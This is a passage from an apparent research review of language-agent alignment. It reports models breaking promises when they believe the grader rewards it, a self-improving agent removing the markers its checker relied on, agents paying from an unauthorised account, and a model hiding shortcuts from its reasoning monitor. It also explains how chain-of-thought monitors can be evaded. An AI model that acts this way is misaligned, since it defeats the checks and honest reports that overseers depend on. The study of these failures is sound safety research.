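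The estimates are also meant to allow for the chance that developers choose another design. If language agents removed the difficulty completely and Carlsmith's 40% still held for all other designs, one would have to be at least 90% sure that AGI will consist of language agents to bring the average down to 4%.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini correctly expected language agents to spread because they are capable and easy to use. But they also treated language agents as an alternative to agents trained by reinforcement learning, and recommended investing in language agents instead. The leading agents of 2026 are both, because developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model itself on the sort of work the agent will do.

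### The model that reads the goal

The case for stating goals in words is strongest when nothing in the system searches for behaviour that scores well. The instruction "put the red bricks on the blue ones" doesn't include a reward for height that an agent could exploit. But many agents pursue both a goal stated in words and a score. A programming agent told to fix a bug runs tests and keeps changing the code until they pass, so the tests act as an evaluator, and deleting a failing test would satisfy it. Agents can exploit an evaluator in this way without any change to the model's weights, as in the production system that Wahi studied. An agent asked to make its posts popular could adjust each post based on how many people shared the last one, and gradually become more hostile because hostile posts get shared.

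One of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own examples shows a gap in the reply to misgeneralization. They cite Shah and colleagues' finding about InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions. When someone asked it how to steal without getting caught, it explained how. It had apparently learned to be helpful whether or not the request was harmful. A language agent uses a model of this kind to interpret the goal written in its memory. Even though the wording of that goal stays the same in every situation, what the model does with it depends on how the model's training generalizes.

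Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered whether a future model, which they called GPT-10, might develop its own goals and write plans that secretly served them. They gave three reasons for thinking this less pressing than it seems. The model isn't told that its answers drive an agent and doesn't know how the agent is built, so it would have no reason to mislead anyone and wouldn't know which answers would help it. Its weights don't change while the agent runs. And if it stored a long-term scheme in the agent's memory, people could read it there.

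The claim about ignorance was a fair description of Smallville. GPT-3.5 received requests such as whether John should react to seeing his son in the garden, and could have taken them for exercises in fiction. A model that has learned to write code, use tools and pass automatic checks over thousands of practice tasks is in a very different position, because knowing that it is an agent and that something is scoring it can help it score well. Frozen weights are no protection against habits that the model acquired before anyone froze them. The point about readable memory still has force, although a goal that is already in the weights doesn't need to be written down. (Whether a model's written reasoning shows why it acts is a separate question, which the case of Google's Gemini 4 Argon takes up.)

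### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published an experiment on how reinforcement learning affects such a model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores the model, usually in training.

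This is hard to detect, because a model whose goal is to get its grader's approval behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, whenever the grader and developers agree. Telling the model in a prompt that they disagree doesn't help much, since a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. One model in the paper chose what users wanted, but gave as its reason that graders would reward that choice.

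The researchers changed the model's beliefs through further training instead. They wrote descriptions of fictional worlds in which, for example, OpenAI's grader favours one style of code and its leadership favours another. A language model expanded each description into about 4,600 articles, memos and transcripts. They then trained two copies of the model being tested, one on documents in which the grader prefers style A and leadership prefers B, and one on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

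gap = (rate of A when the grader wants A) − (rate of A when the grader wants B)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The opposing authority is essential because when the researchers changed beliefs about only one party in early trials, models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

To check the method, they first trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please OpenAI's leadership and one to please users. The method identified the right target for the first two copies on all four sets of coding tasks. It identified the third copy's target on only one set, and on the other three that copy leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think the third copy had learned its role less firmly.

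They then tested four checkpoints, or copies saved at different stages of training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. The increase was clear on simple Python problems, but the results were mixed on two other sets. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between users, leadership and European law, with no grader involved.

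The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it can't finish its task without it.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Broke its promise when it believed the reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
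| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief about doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, produced the same pattern. In one example the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats lying as a serious failure and reasoned that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass. It promised not to use the tool and then used it.

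This bears directly on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's assumption that a language model inside an agent would have no understanding of how its answers affect what happens. The o3 checkpoints had beliefs about what was scoring them and acted on those beliefs. Some also searched for the grading script and read it. Højmark and colleagues collect similar signs from other companies. In Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found traces of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, in cases where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

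Deceptive alignment requires, among other conditions, a system that can model the fact that something is selecting it and has some idea what for. A late o3 checkpoint appears to meet this condition, which Soar agents and the satellite controller came nowhere near meeting. This is the most important change for the mesa-optimization argument. The experiment doesn't establish the other conditions, because its method can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some further goal. Reward-seeking also doesn't require an inner search. It looks most like goal misgeneralization, in which the model learns to do what the grader rewards instead of what the developers intend.

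One reason for caution is that the checkpoints never had the safety training that a released model gets, though Højmark and colleagues worry that such training may only teach a model what graders reward in particular settings. Another is that the experiment implanted both preferences through training. The most direct test of the claim about language agents would set a trained habit against a goal written in an agent's memory. The promise comes closest to this, since it was an explicit commitment in the model's own words.

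The effect also doesn't appear in every model, and its size seems to depend on the model and its training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried but failed to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues tested two open models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, that training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

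### Why a habit nobody rewarded can spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for why some of a model's traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The aim is to replace verbal arguments about what training favours with measurable, testable quantities, so that developers can find and remove the particular pressure behind a bad trait.

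*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the question with the Price equation, which biologists use to track a trait in a population:

change in average trait = Cov(w, s)/w̄ + E(w·Δs)/w̄

In biology, s is how strongly an individual shows the trait, w is its number of offspring, and w̄ is the average number. The first term measures selection, and its covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The second term covers differences between parents and offspring. For a language model, the individuals are its attempts at a task, and reward takes the place of offspring.

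Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and those attempts earn an average reward of 0.8 while the rest earn 0.6. If each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the share that involves thinking about the grader rises to about 13% after one round and 66% after ten. It would rise just as fast if thinking about the grader contributed nothing to the reward and only tended to accompany careful work. EURISKO's H59 similarly gained credit by appearing alongside other rules' successes, although H59 itself caused those appearances.

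*Trait Hitchhiking* tested this on patterns of activity inside a model. The experimenters measured the patterns at the model's twelfth layer and trained only the layers after it, so the same text always produced the same pattern. This sets the second term of the equation to zero. They rewarded only correct answers. Over 20 rounds of training, a pattern's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became more or less common, though the size of the change varied between patterns.

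Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make reward-seeking more common, because working out what the grader rewards scores well on many kinds of task. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training also makes reward-seeking more likely. The reasoning resembles Hubinger and colleagues' argument that varied tasks favour built-in search. If 1,000 rounds of training are split evenly among 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is useful in 100 rounds, and with 100 kinds it is useful in only 10. A strategy that works on every kind is useful in all 1,000 rounds in both cases. In the toy model, even a very rare tendency to think about reward comes to dominate if training is varied enough. This is a problem for developers, because varied training is also the standard remedy for goal misgeneralization.

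### A committee that checks its own plans

The best defense of language agents doesn't assume that the model is harmless. In *Internal Independent Review for Language Model Agent Alignment*, Seth Herd (2023) proposes that the scaffold send every plan to fresh copies of a language model before the agent acts. Some copies would answer scripted prompts about how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect might be. Others would estimate how likely each bad outcome is, and the scaffold would average their estimates. If the estimated danger exceeded a threshold, the agent would have to revise the plan or ask a person.

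Herd compares such an agent to a committee that brings in a new member for each question. A copy that has seen only the plan hasn't been influenced by the reasoning that produced it. To do deliberate harm, one copy would have to outwit all the others. The review should also take little extra work to adopt, because developers already want to know whether a plan will work, and the same process can check whether it is safe. Herd describes the approach as messy, and would combine it with written safety goals, safety training for the model and outside review of the agent's transcripts. He thinks it is the best available plan because companies might use it.

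The main weakness is that the committee members are so similar. Suppose one reviewer misses 10% of harmful plans. If three reviewers make unrelated mistakes, all three will miss only 0.1%. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that every copy shares, about 5% of harmful plans will get through no matter how many copies the scaffold consults. Herd suggests mixing different language models, which helps to the extent that their training differs. If reinforcement learning tends to make models seek reward, models from several companies may share that tendency. A plan can also contain phrases that sway its reviewers, such as a claim that it is very safe and beneficial.

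Herd sees no direct pressure on the model to deceive its reviewers as long as nobody trains the agent further with reinforcement learning. Critics replied that developers were bound to use such training because it would make agents more capable. Herd answered that the review would only approve or block plans and would never serve as a training signal. Training a model to produce plans that pass review may teach it to satisfy the reviewers instead of being safe. This pressure is much weaker if developers use the review only as a veto, though Herd admits that they will be tempted to weaken any review that blocks too many plans. In *System 2 Alignment*, a later version of the proposal, he hopes that a similar check could also keep an agent from gradually reinterpreting its goals.

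Some defenders also question the critics' framework. Alignment researchers often divide the problem into choosing the right training objective (outer alignment) and getting the system to adopt it (inner alignment). This division assumes that a blind training process produces the dangerous part and that nobody can read the result. The defenders argue that in a language agent this describes only the model, and that one pass through the model may be too short a computation to plan anything dangerous by itself. They argue that the long-term planning happens in a loop that people wrote and can edit, so aligning it would be more like drafting a constitution than training an animal.

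That was a reasonable account of AutoGPT and other early agents, whose planning loops were short programs wrapped around a model that had not been trained to act as an agent. It fits less well once developers train the model on whole tasks. Reinforcement learning then rewards a complete sequence of steps, including the planning, so the loop's behaviour comes partly from training even if its code is ten lines long. The distinction between inner and outer alignment applies again to that part of the agent.

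Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, proposed a stricter approach in 2023 called cognitive emulation. The company wants to build systems that reason in steps like a person's, so that people can follow how they reach a result and know in advance what they can't do. Conjecture considers predictable limits more achievable than perfect values. Unlike Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, it treats the unexplained part of a language model as the danger and tries to rely on that part as little as possible. If such a system designed a bridge, an engineer should be able to check every step, and no step should require a leap that only a neural network could make.

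This would answer the objection about trained habits better than a scaffold alone does, since a component that handles only small, checkable steps has little opportunity to pursue a goal of its own. The difficulty is commercial as much as technical, because developers would have to give up abilities they can't explain. According to Højmark and colleagues, the leading companies are instead expanding reinforcement learning on a massive scale.

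## The Darwin Gödel Machine and other agents that rewrite their own code or notes

The o3 experiment dealt with habits that reinforcement learning had put into a model's weights. Reward hacking also happens when a developer freezes the weights and lets an agent improve only the code, instructions and notes in its scaffold. It requires only a flawed score and a search that favours whatever scores well. People can read every change to a scaffold, which makes this look like a safer way for an agent to learn.

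### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are hardly ever possible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model with frozen weights, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

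1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that scored well on a coding benchmark and have few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark run and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, then more if it does well enough.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

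A working agent with a low score stays in the archive but is less likely to be chosen as a parent. Suppose, as a simplification, that an agent's chance of being chosen is proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of offspring. An agent that solves 40% of tasks and has three offspring gets a weight of 0.1, while one that solves 20% and has none gets 0.2, so the weaker agent is twice as likely to be the next parent. Keeping weaker agents helped produce the best agent, whose line of descent twice passed through an agent that had scored worse than its parent.

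Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements from the SWE-bench run carried over to Polyglot, where that agent scored 28.9%. They also carried over when Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer model, with which the original scaffold solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one 59.5%. Typical changes were an editing tool that replaced a few words instead of a whole file, and a procedure that made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

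### A perfect score for removing the evidence

In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text without running anything. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed when none had run. Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, calls this reward hacking in *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. It looks more like an ordinary error, because the agent later read the false log and wrongly concluded that its code had passed.

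An attempt to fix the problem produced a much clearer case. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 rounds with a new score that rewarded agents for not inventing tool results. The scaffold added special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating the log, so a checking program lowered the agent's score.

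Agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the logging and tried remedies such as deleting invented results from the output. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two changes in its line of descent. One of these removed the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The underlying problem remained, but the checker could no longer detect it without the markers.

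The change is a few dozen lines long and anyone can read it. A comment in the code describes it as using a "structured format instead of text markers", which sounds like tidying up. As with EURISKO's H59, readers can't see what is wrong unless they know how another part of the program uses the record. The code also doesn't show whether the model was trying to defeat the checker or just preferred another format, and the change would score better in either case.

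Sakana AI says the traceable history of changes let the team catch this quickly. It also helped that the team had designed the markers and that a perfect score after two changes is suspicious. Zhang and colleagues report that agents cheated this way more often when they could read the checking code, so the researchers hid that code from them.

### An audit, and a system that cheated less

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to examine the published records of several self-improving systems. The model flagged at least one suspect change in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds. The best agents at the end of the system's runs contained an average of 3.5 such changes, some from the first ten rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers, Zhang and colleagues, had found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in their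 own review.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The audit counts any change that breaks a rule about how the system runs, measures, selects or records results, even if the change was accidental and didn't raise the score. An incomplete log can qualify. The auditor also makes mistakes. In tests, it found 74.9% of the faults that the researchers had planted and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits planted in the same places. If a round contained ten such edits and the auditor's errors were independent, it would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. Ordinary edits may be easier to judge, since the researchers designed the harmless ones to resemble the faults. Even so, the 63.1% is better read as the share of rounds worth rechecking than as a rate of cheating.

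AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, is the best evidence that self-improvement need not increase cheating. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's two loops. In one, an inner agent improves a piece of code and can see a public score as it works. In the other, an outer agent rewrites the inner agent, and the system keeps a rewrite only if the inner agent's solutions do better than before on hidden data. In eight days, the system kept seven of 99 proposed rewrites.

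The researchers then measured reward hacking on a kind of task that had played no part in the selection, speeding up small programs for graphics chips. They counted a case as hacking if a program ran faster by itself but not when they used it to train a neural network. The original agent did this in about 21 of 38 cases (55%) and the final one in about 12 (32%). Weco's best human-designed agent did it in 39%. The sample is small, and the researchers can't tell which rewrites were responsible, but hiding the score that decides survival is a plausible reason why selection didn't favour cheating.

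The final agent also fixed one task's scoring program, which had marked every test case as failed whenever any one failed. The fix was legitimate, but an agent that can repair its own scoring can also corrupt it. Lenat's protected layer of code addressed this problem.

Reading the final agent's code can also mislead people. The code contains a rule that penalises solutions with unusual scores, apparently to avoid choosing one that was merely lucky. When the researchers replayed the rule on past runs, it had never changed which solution the agent chose. Srikanth and colleagues call the agents complex and difficult to interpret, and they don't know which parts improve performance and which are leftovers from earlier rounds. People can therefore mistake ordinary code, like a language model's written plan, for the reason behind behaviour it doesn't affect.

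### Reward hacking within a single task

An agent doesn't need an archive, or even a second version of itself, for something similar to happen. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, presents experiments first published with colleagues in 2024 on what they called in-context reward hacking. The model acts, sees the result in its prompt and acts again. Let R measure success at the stated goal and S measure harmful side effects. In-context reward hacking occurs if both are higher at the end of the process than at the start:

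R(w₀) < R(wₙ) and S(w₀) < S(wₙ)

Here w₀ is the state of the world at the start, and wₙ is its state after n steps. No training takes place, so the change comes entirely from what the model reads.

In an experiment by Pan and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote social media posts about 100 news stories in the style of four media organisations. After each draft, GPT-3.5 chose the more engaging of the new post and the previous winner, and GPT-4 then tried to beat its choice. Over about ten rounds, the posts became more engaging and more toxic, according to automatic measures with no human readers. One post about a deadly crowd crush in Seoul asked for prayers in its first draft and warned that "it could be YOUR city next" in its last. Average toxicity stayed low, at roughly 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling GPT-4 to avoid toxic posts weakened the effect but didn't remove it. When the experimenters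 tried three sizes of Claude 3, the effect was worse in the larger models.

Pan calls this output refinement, because the model keeps improving one piece of work. In policy refinement, the model changes its approach after something goes wrong. To test policy refinement, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were given 144 simulated tasks with tools that sometimes returned errors. One task was to send John $332, but the account didn't have enough money. The agent tried and failed to add funds, then found the user's other account and paid from that without asking. Violations tended to become more severe as errors increased.

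The evidence that errors also made these agents more successful is weaker. Pan's measure is a running total of helpfulness across tasks with more and more errors, so it can't fall as the number of errors increases. It does show that the agents completed some tasks despite errors, which is enough to explain why persistence can be dangerous.

Those models are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. *COBALT* (2026) gave recent models faulty tests and found that the models often adapted their code to pass them. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study of agents that repeatedly optimised code. The share of cases in which the score improved without any real benefit rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

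### Skills and notes that outlast the task

The hostile posts affect nothing after the conversation ends. If an agent saves what it has learned, however, a mistake can spread to later tasks. Voyager, an agent that plays the building game Minecraft, shows how this kind of store works. As Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, describe it, the agent builds a library of skills, each of them a short program:

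1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the player's situation, such as making a stone shovel.
2. It writes a program for the task, with the five most relevant programs from the library in its prompt.
3. The program runs, and GPT-4 revises it in response to error messages and feedback from the game.
4. A separate copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete. If it is, the program enters the library under a written description. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.

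New skills can call old ones, so the agent doesn't have to keep solving the same problems. In a new Minecraft world, Voyager made a diamond pickaxe in all three trials, after an average of 19 rounds of prompting. Without the skill library, it succeeded twice and took an average of 36 rounds. The library also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which had failed all four test tasks by itself but completed three of them at least once with Voyager's skills.

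Voyager adds a skill to its library after a model judges that the skill has worked once, and later retrieves it because its description resembles the new task. Voyager doesn't work out which circumstances the skill depends on, whereas Soar tries to do this when it learns a chunk. People can read the skill's program, but they still have to work out where it is safe to use.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested this with 25 pairs of tasks. The first task led an agent to write a tool, and the second tempted it to reuse the tool where that could be dangerous. For example, a program that unpacks archives is harmless until someone gives it an archive designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from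 customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which could identify patients.

Shao and colleagues call such unintended changes misevolution. They also tested what happened when agents accumulated notes or changed their workflow, the sequence of calls an agent makes to its model. One agent summarised strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. For the other, a program called AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for a workflow that solved more programming problems. Shao and colleagues then asked both agents for harmful code.

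| What changed | Result | Before | After | After adding a caution to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Agent refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Notes | Harmful request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Agent refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful request succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The weights stayed the same in both tests, and neither agent had practised anything harmful. The simple cautions, such as telling the agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself, recovered only a small part of the lost safety.

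Nobody was scoring the agents on harmful requests, so these declines are not clearly reward hacking. The behavior of a simulated customer service agent was closer to it. The agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then gave an unjustified refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it had concluded that refunds earn high ratings, and its safety had fallen sharply. The ratings were a flawed evaluator, and one success was enough for the agent to start exploiting them. This was a single run with only ten test questions at each check. In a larger test, misleading memories made models choose unsafe actions in 71.8% of cases on average, but the researchers had written those memories. The test shows how readily models follow bad notes but gives little evidence about how often they would write them.

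Anyone who read the customer service agent's notes could find the lesson about refunds and delete it, which is an advantage of notes over habits in a network's weights. But someone has to keep checking the notes, because they change while the agent is in use. Mistakes in feedback can also damage correct text. Wahi reports an incident in which corrupted labels led to the removal of correct compliance rules from a prompt.

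### Does this selection produce a mesa-optimizer?

The Darwin Gödel Machine, AIDE² and AFlow count as base optimizers because they search among possible programs for ones that score well. They try far fewer candidates than neural network training does, but each candidate comes from a language model that can read earlier results and reason about what to change. Voyager is a borderline case because it only checks whether a skill works and doesn't rank skills. The agent that paid John from the wrong account doesn't qualify because nothing compared alternative versions of it.

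Freezing the weights limits what such a search can find. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that frozen weights probably cap the system's quality but don't make its progress predictable, because new code can keep expanding the range of programs the search can reach.

A base optimizer doesn't necessarily produce a mesa-optimizer. Agent 114 cheated by making a single edit to its log, and that edit didn't search for anything or have an objective. A stored refund policy and a Voyager skill that follows fixed steps also don't search or have objectives.

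Some of the selected programs do contain a search, though. The best Darwin Gödel Machine agents produce several solutions and have a model choose among them, a step that people didn't write into the original agent. AFlow arrived at a similar design, which generates three answers and picks one. This step made its workflow less safe. When someone asked for malicious software, it chose a detailed answer that communicated with an attacker's server over a harmless one that only printed text. On ordinary programming problems, choosing the more complete answer would usually help.

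AFlow's workflow roughly satisfies two of the three premises of the mesa-optimization argument. A search over programs selected it by its score, and it compares possible outputs, though it compares only three and stops running when the request ends. The third premise mostly fails because AFlow assembles workflows from ready-made parts, and its developers wrote the part that chooses among answers, including the model's instructions for choosing. The model's judgement still affects the choice, and here it gave bad results in a situation that the score had never covered.

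The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to satisfying all three premises, because its agents wrote their own step for choosing among solutions. But that step is meant only to pick the best solution to the current task, and Zhang and colleagues report no case in which it selected for anything else. AIDE²'s inner agent searches much more extensively, but the researchers supply the score it tries to improve.

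Deceptive alignment would require much more, including a further goal for the agent to protect. A Darwin Gödel Machine agent reads its own benchmark results and knows that it should change its code to do better, so it has some idea of what the system selects for. But nothing in the published runs suggests that any agent had a further goal.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also can't edit the procedure that picks parents and maintains the archive. Some later systems have fewer restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes how one of them, Hyperagents, can change its own self-modification procedure. The audit flagged 73.6% of that system's rounds, and 59% of the flagged changes affected how it evaluated results. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, no single part of the process that the audit singled out accounted for more than 30%. The same doubts about false alarms apply, and the two systems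 differ in other ways, but an agent that can change more of its own procedures has more opportunities to change its score without improving its work.

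## Google's Gemini 4 Argon: whether written reasoning shows why an agent acts

When an agent rewrites its own code, people can read every change, but the code doesn't show why the language model proposed it. The model's written reasoning might show why. Leading models now reason in text, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer, and developers search this text for signs of cheating. In October 2026, Google published figures from a training run in which a model cheated more but wrote about it less.

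### A penalty in the wrong place

The run that Google described when it released Gemini 4 Argon was a small one that used a different model and played no part in any model Google released. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (reward hacking) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google avoids penalising that text.

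During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

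If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the changes look like this:

| Shortcuts, for every 100 at the start | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, the number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only a tenth. Hacking words fell much more, which suggests that the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned. Anyone who tracked only those words would have thought the problem was more than half solved.

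In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, but the evidence is limited to one small run, which Google analysed afterwards, and one comparison.

### Why the penalty rewards silence

In an example with made-up numbers, a model earns 1 point if its program passes the tests and loses half a point if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. Honest work passes 60% of the time and shortcuts pass 95% of the time. Each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its average reward, as in the earlier example of a model that thinks about its grader.

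| Behaviour | Average reward | Share at the start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.60 | 70% | 66% | 19% |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.45 | 27% | 6% | Under 1% |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.95 | 3% | 28% | 81% |

The penalty makes honest work more rewarding than an open shortcut, as its designers wanted. But a model can avoid the penalty either by working honestly or by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning, and the penalty doesn't favour one over the other. Here the outcome depends on the tests, which favour the shortcut. After five rounds, admitted shortcuts have fallen by more than three-quarters, while the total rate of shortcuts has risen from 30% to 34%.

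Without the penalty, shortcuts would spread even faster in this example, but nine in ten of them would still be visible in the reasoning. Penalizing the action works better. If a checker read the finished programs, caught half of all shortcuts and gave those no reward, both kinds of shortcut would earn 0.475 on average, less than honest work.

Both premises of the reward hacking argument therefore hold. The evaluator ranks a shortcut the model doesn't mention above honest work, and training is a strong enough search to find it. Not mentioning the shortcut raises the model's score whether or not the model intends to hide anything, just as removing the log markers raised the score of the Darwin Gödel Machine's Agent 114.

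*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's written reasoning can be candid. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, the score depends on the final answer, so the reasoning only has to help produce a good one. It can contain an intention that would lower the score if it appeared in the answer. Scoring the reasoning directly could make it less candid, and so could less obvious pressures. Largely the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give agreeable answers may make its reasoning more agreeable too. Developers who use the reasoning to find and fix flaws in their tests may, over many training runs, select for models whose reasoning reveals less.

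*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a case in which the pressure came from an ordinary training setting, a KL penalty, which penalizes a model for drifting too far from the way it wrote before training. The models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. One plausible explanation is that the original model would have written honest-sounding reasoning, so the penalty for keeping it was very small.

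### Finding out whether the text matters

Researchers call reasoning faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways in which it can fail to be:

- The model has already settled on an answer and writes a justification for it. To detect this, experimenters add something that influences the answer and check whether the reasoning admits it.
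- The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing, but the words don't describe that computation. Experimenters damage the text and see whether performance drops.
- The model encodes information in its choice or order of words. Experimenters reword the text without changing its apparent meaning and see whether performance drops.

The usual way to run the first test is to add a hint to a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint influenced it, and an honest explanation would include that influence. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models' explanations can leave out such influences, and Chen and colleagues found something similar in reasoning models in 2025.

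*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured this in 12 models with downloadable weights, using 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. Reading the reasoning as well as the answers would therefore have reduced the share of cases in which a person missed the hint from 67.2% to 11.8%.

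However, reasoning that omits one influence on an answer can still describe part of the answer's real cause. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes cases that failed a hint test and replaces the entire reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning was helping to produce it, even though it never mentioned the hint.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model in several ways, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning and let the model continue from there, it calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%, so the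 written reasoning clearly affected the answer.

Cutting the written reasoning short changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. The last column below summarises how often an inserted mistake changed the answer, on a scale where 0 means never.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of mistakes |
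|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.31 |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.23 |
| Easy science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.07 |

The model could answer the easy science questions without writing anything, so it had little need for written reasoning. On the logic questions, the reasoning affected the answers without making them much more accurate. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording it made little difference, so Lanham and colleagues found no sign of hidden computation or a hidden code. They also found that larger models relied less on their reasoning on most of the tasks. The model they tested is now very old, but the trend is worrying because today's models can do far more without writing anything down.

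Some models can also recognise faults in reasoning they presented as sound. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) collected solutions containing a blatantly illogical step and asked the model that wrote each one to check it in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a clear error in all 13 of its own. The paper suggests that the strongest models know when they are being illogical, but Claude also reported clear errors in 40 of the 56 other solutions it checked, which makes its 13 detections weaker evidence for that suggestion.

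### Stored text and reasoning text

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that people can understand language agents by reading their text, which includes both the entries in a memory store and the reasoning a model writes. These have different causal roles. The scaffold determines how the agent uses stored entries, so if someone deletes one, later sessions won't have it. But the scaffold doesn't fix the role of the written reasoning, which may or may not be what makes the agent act.

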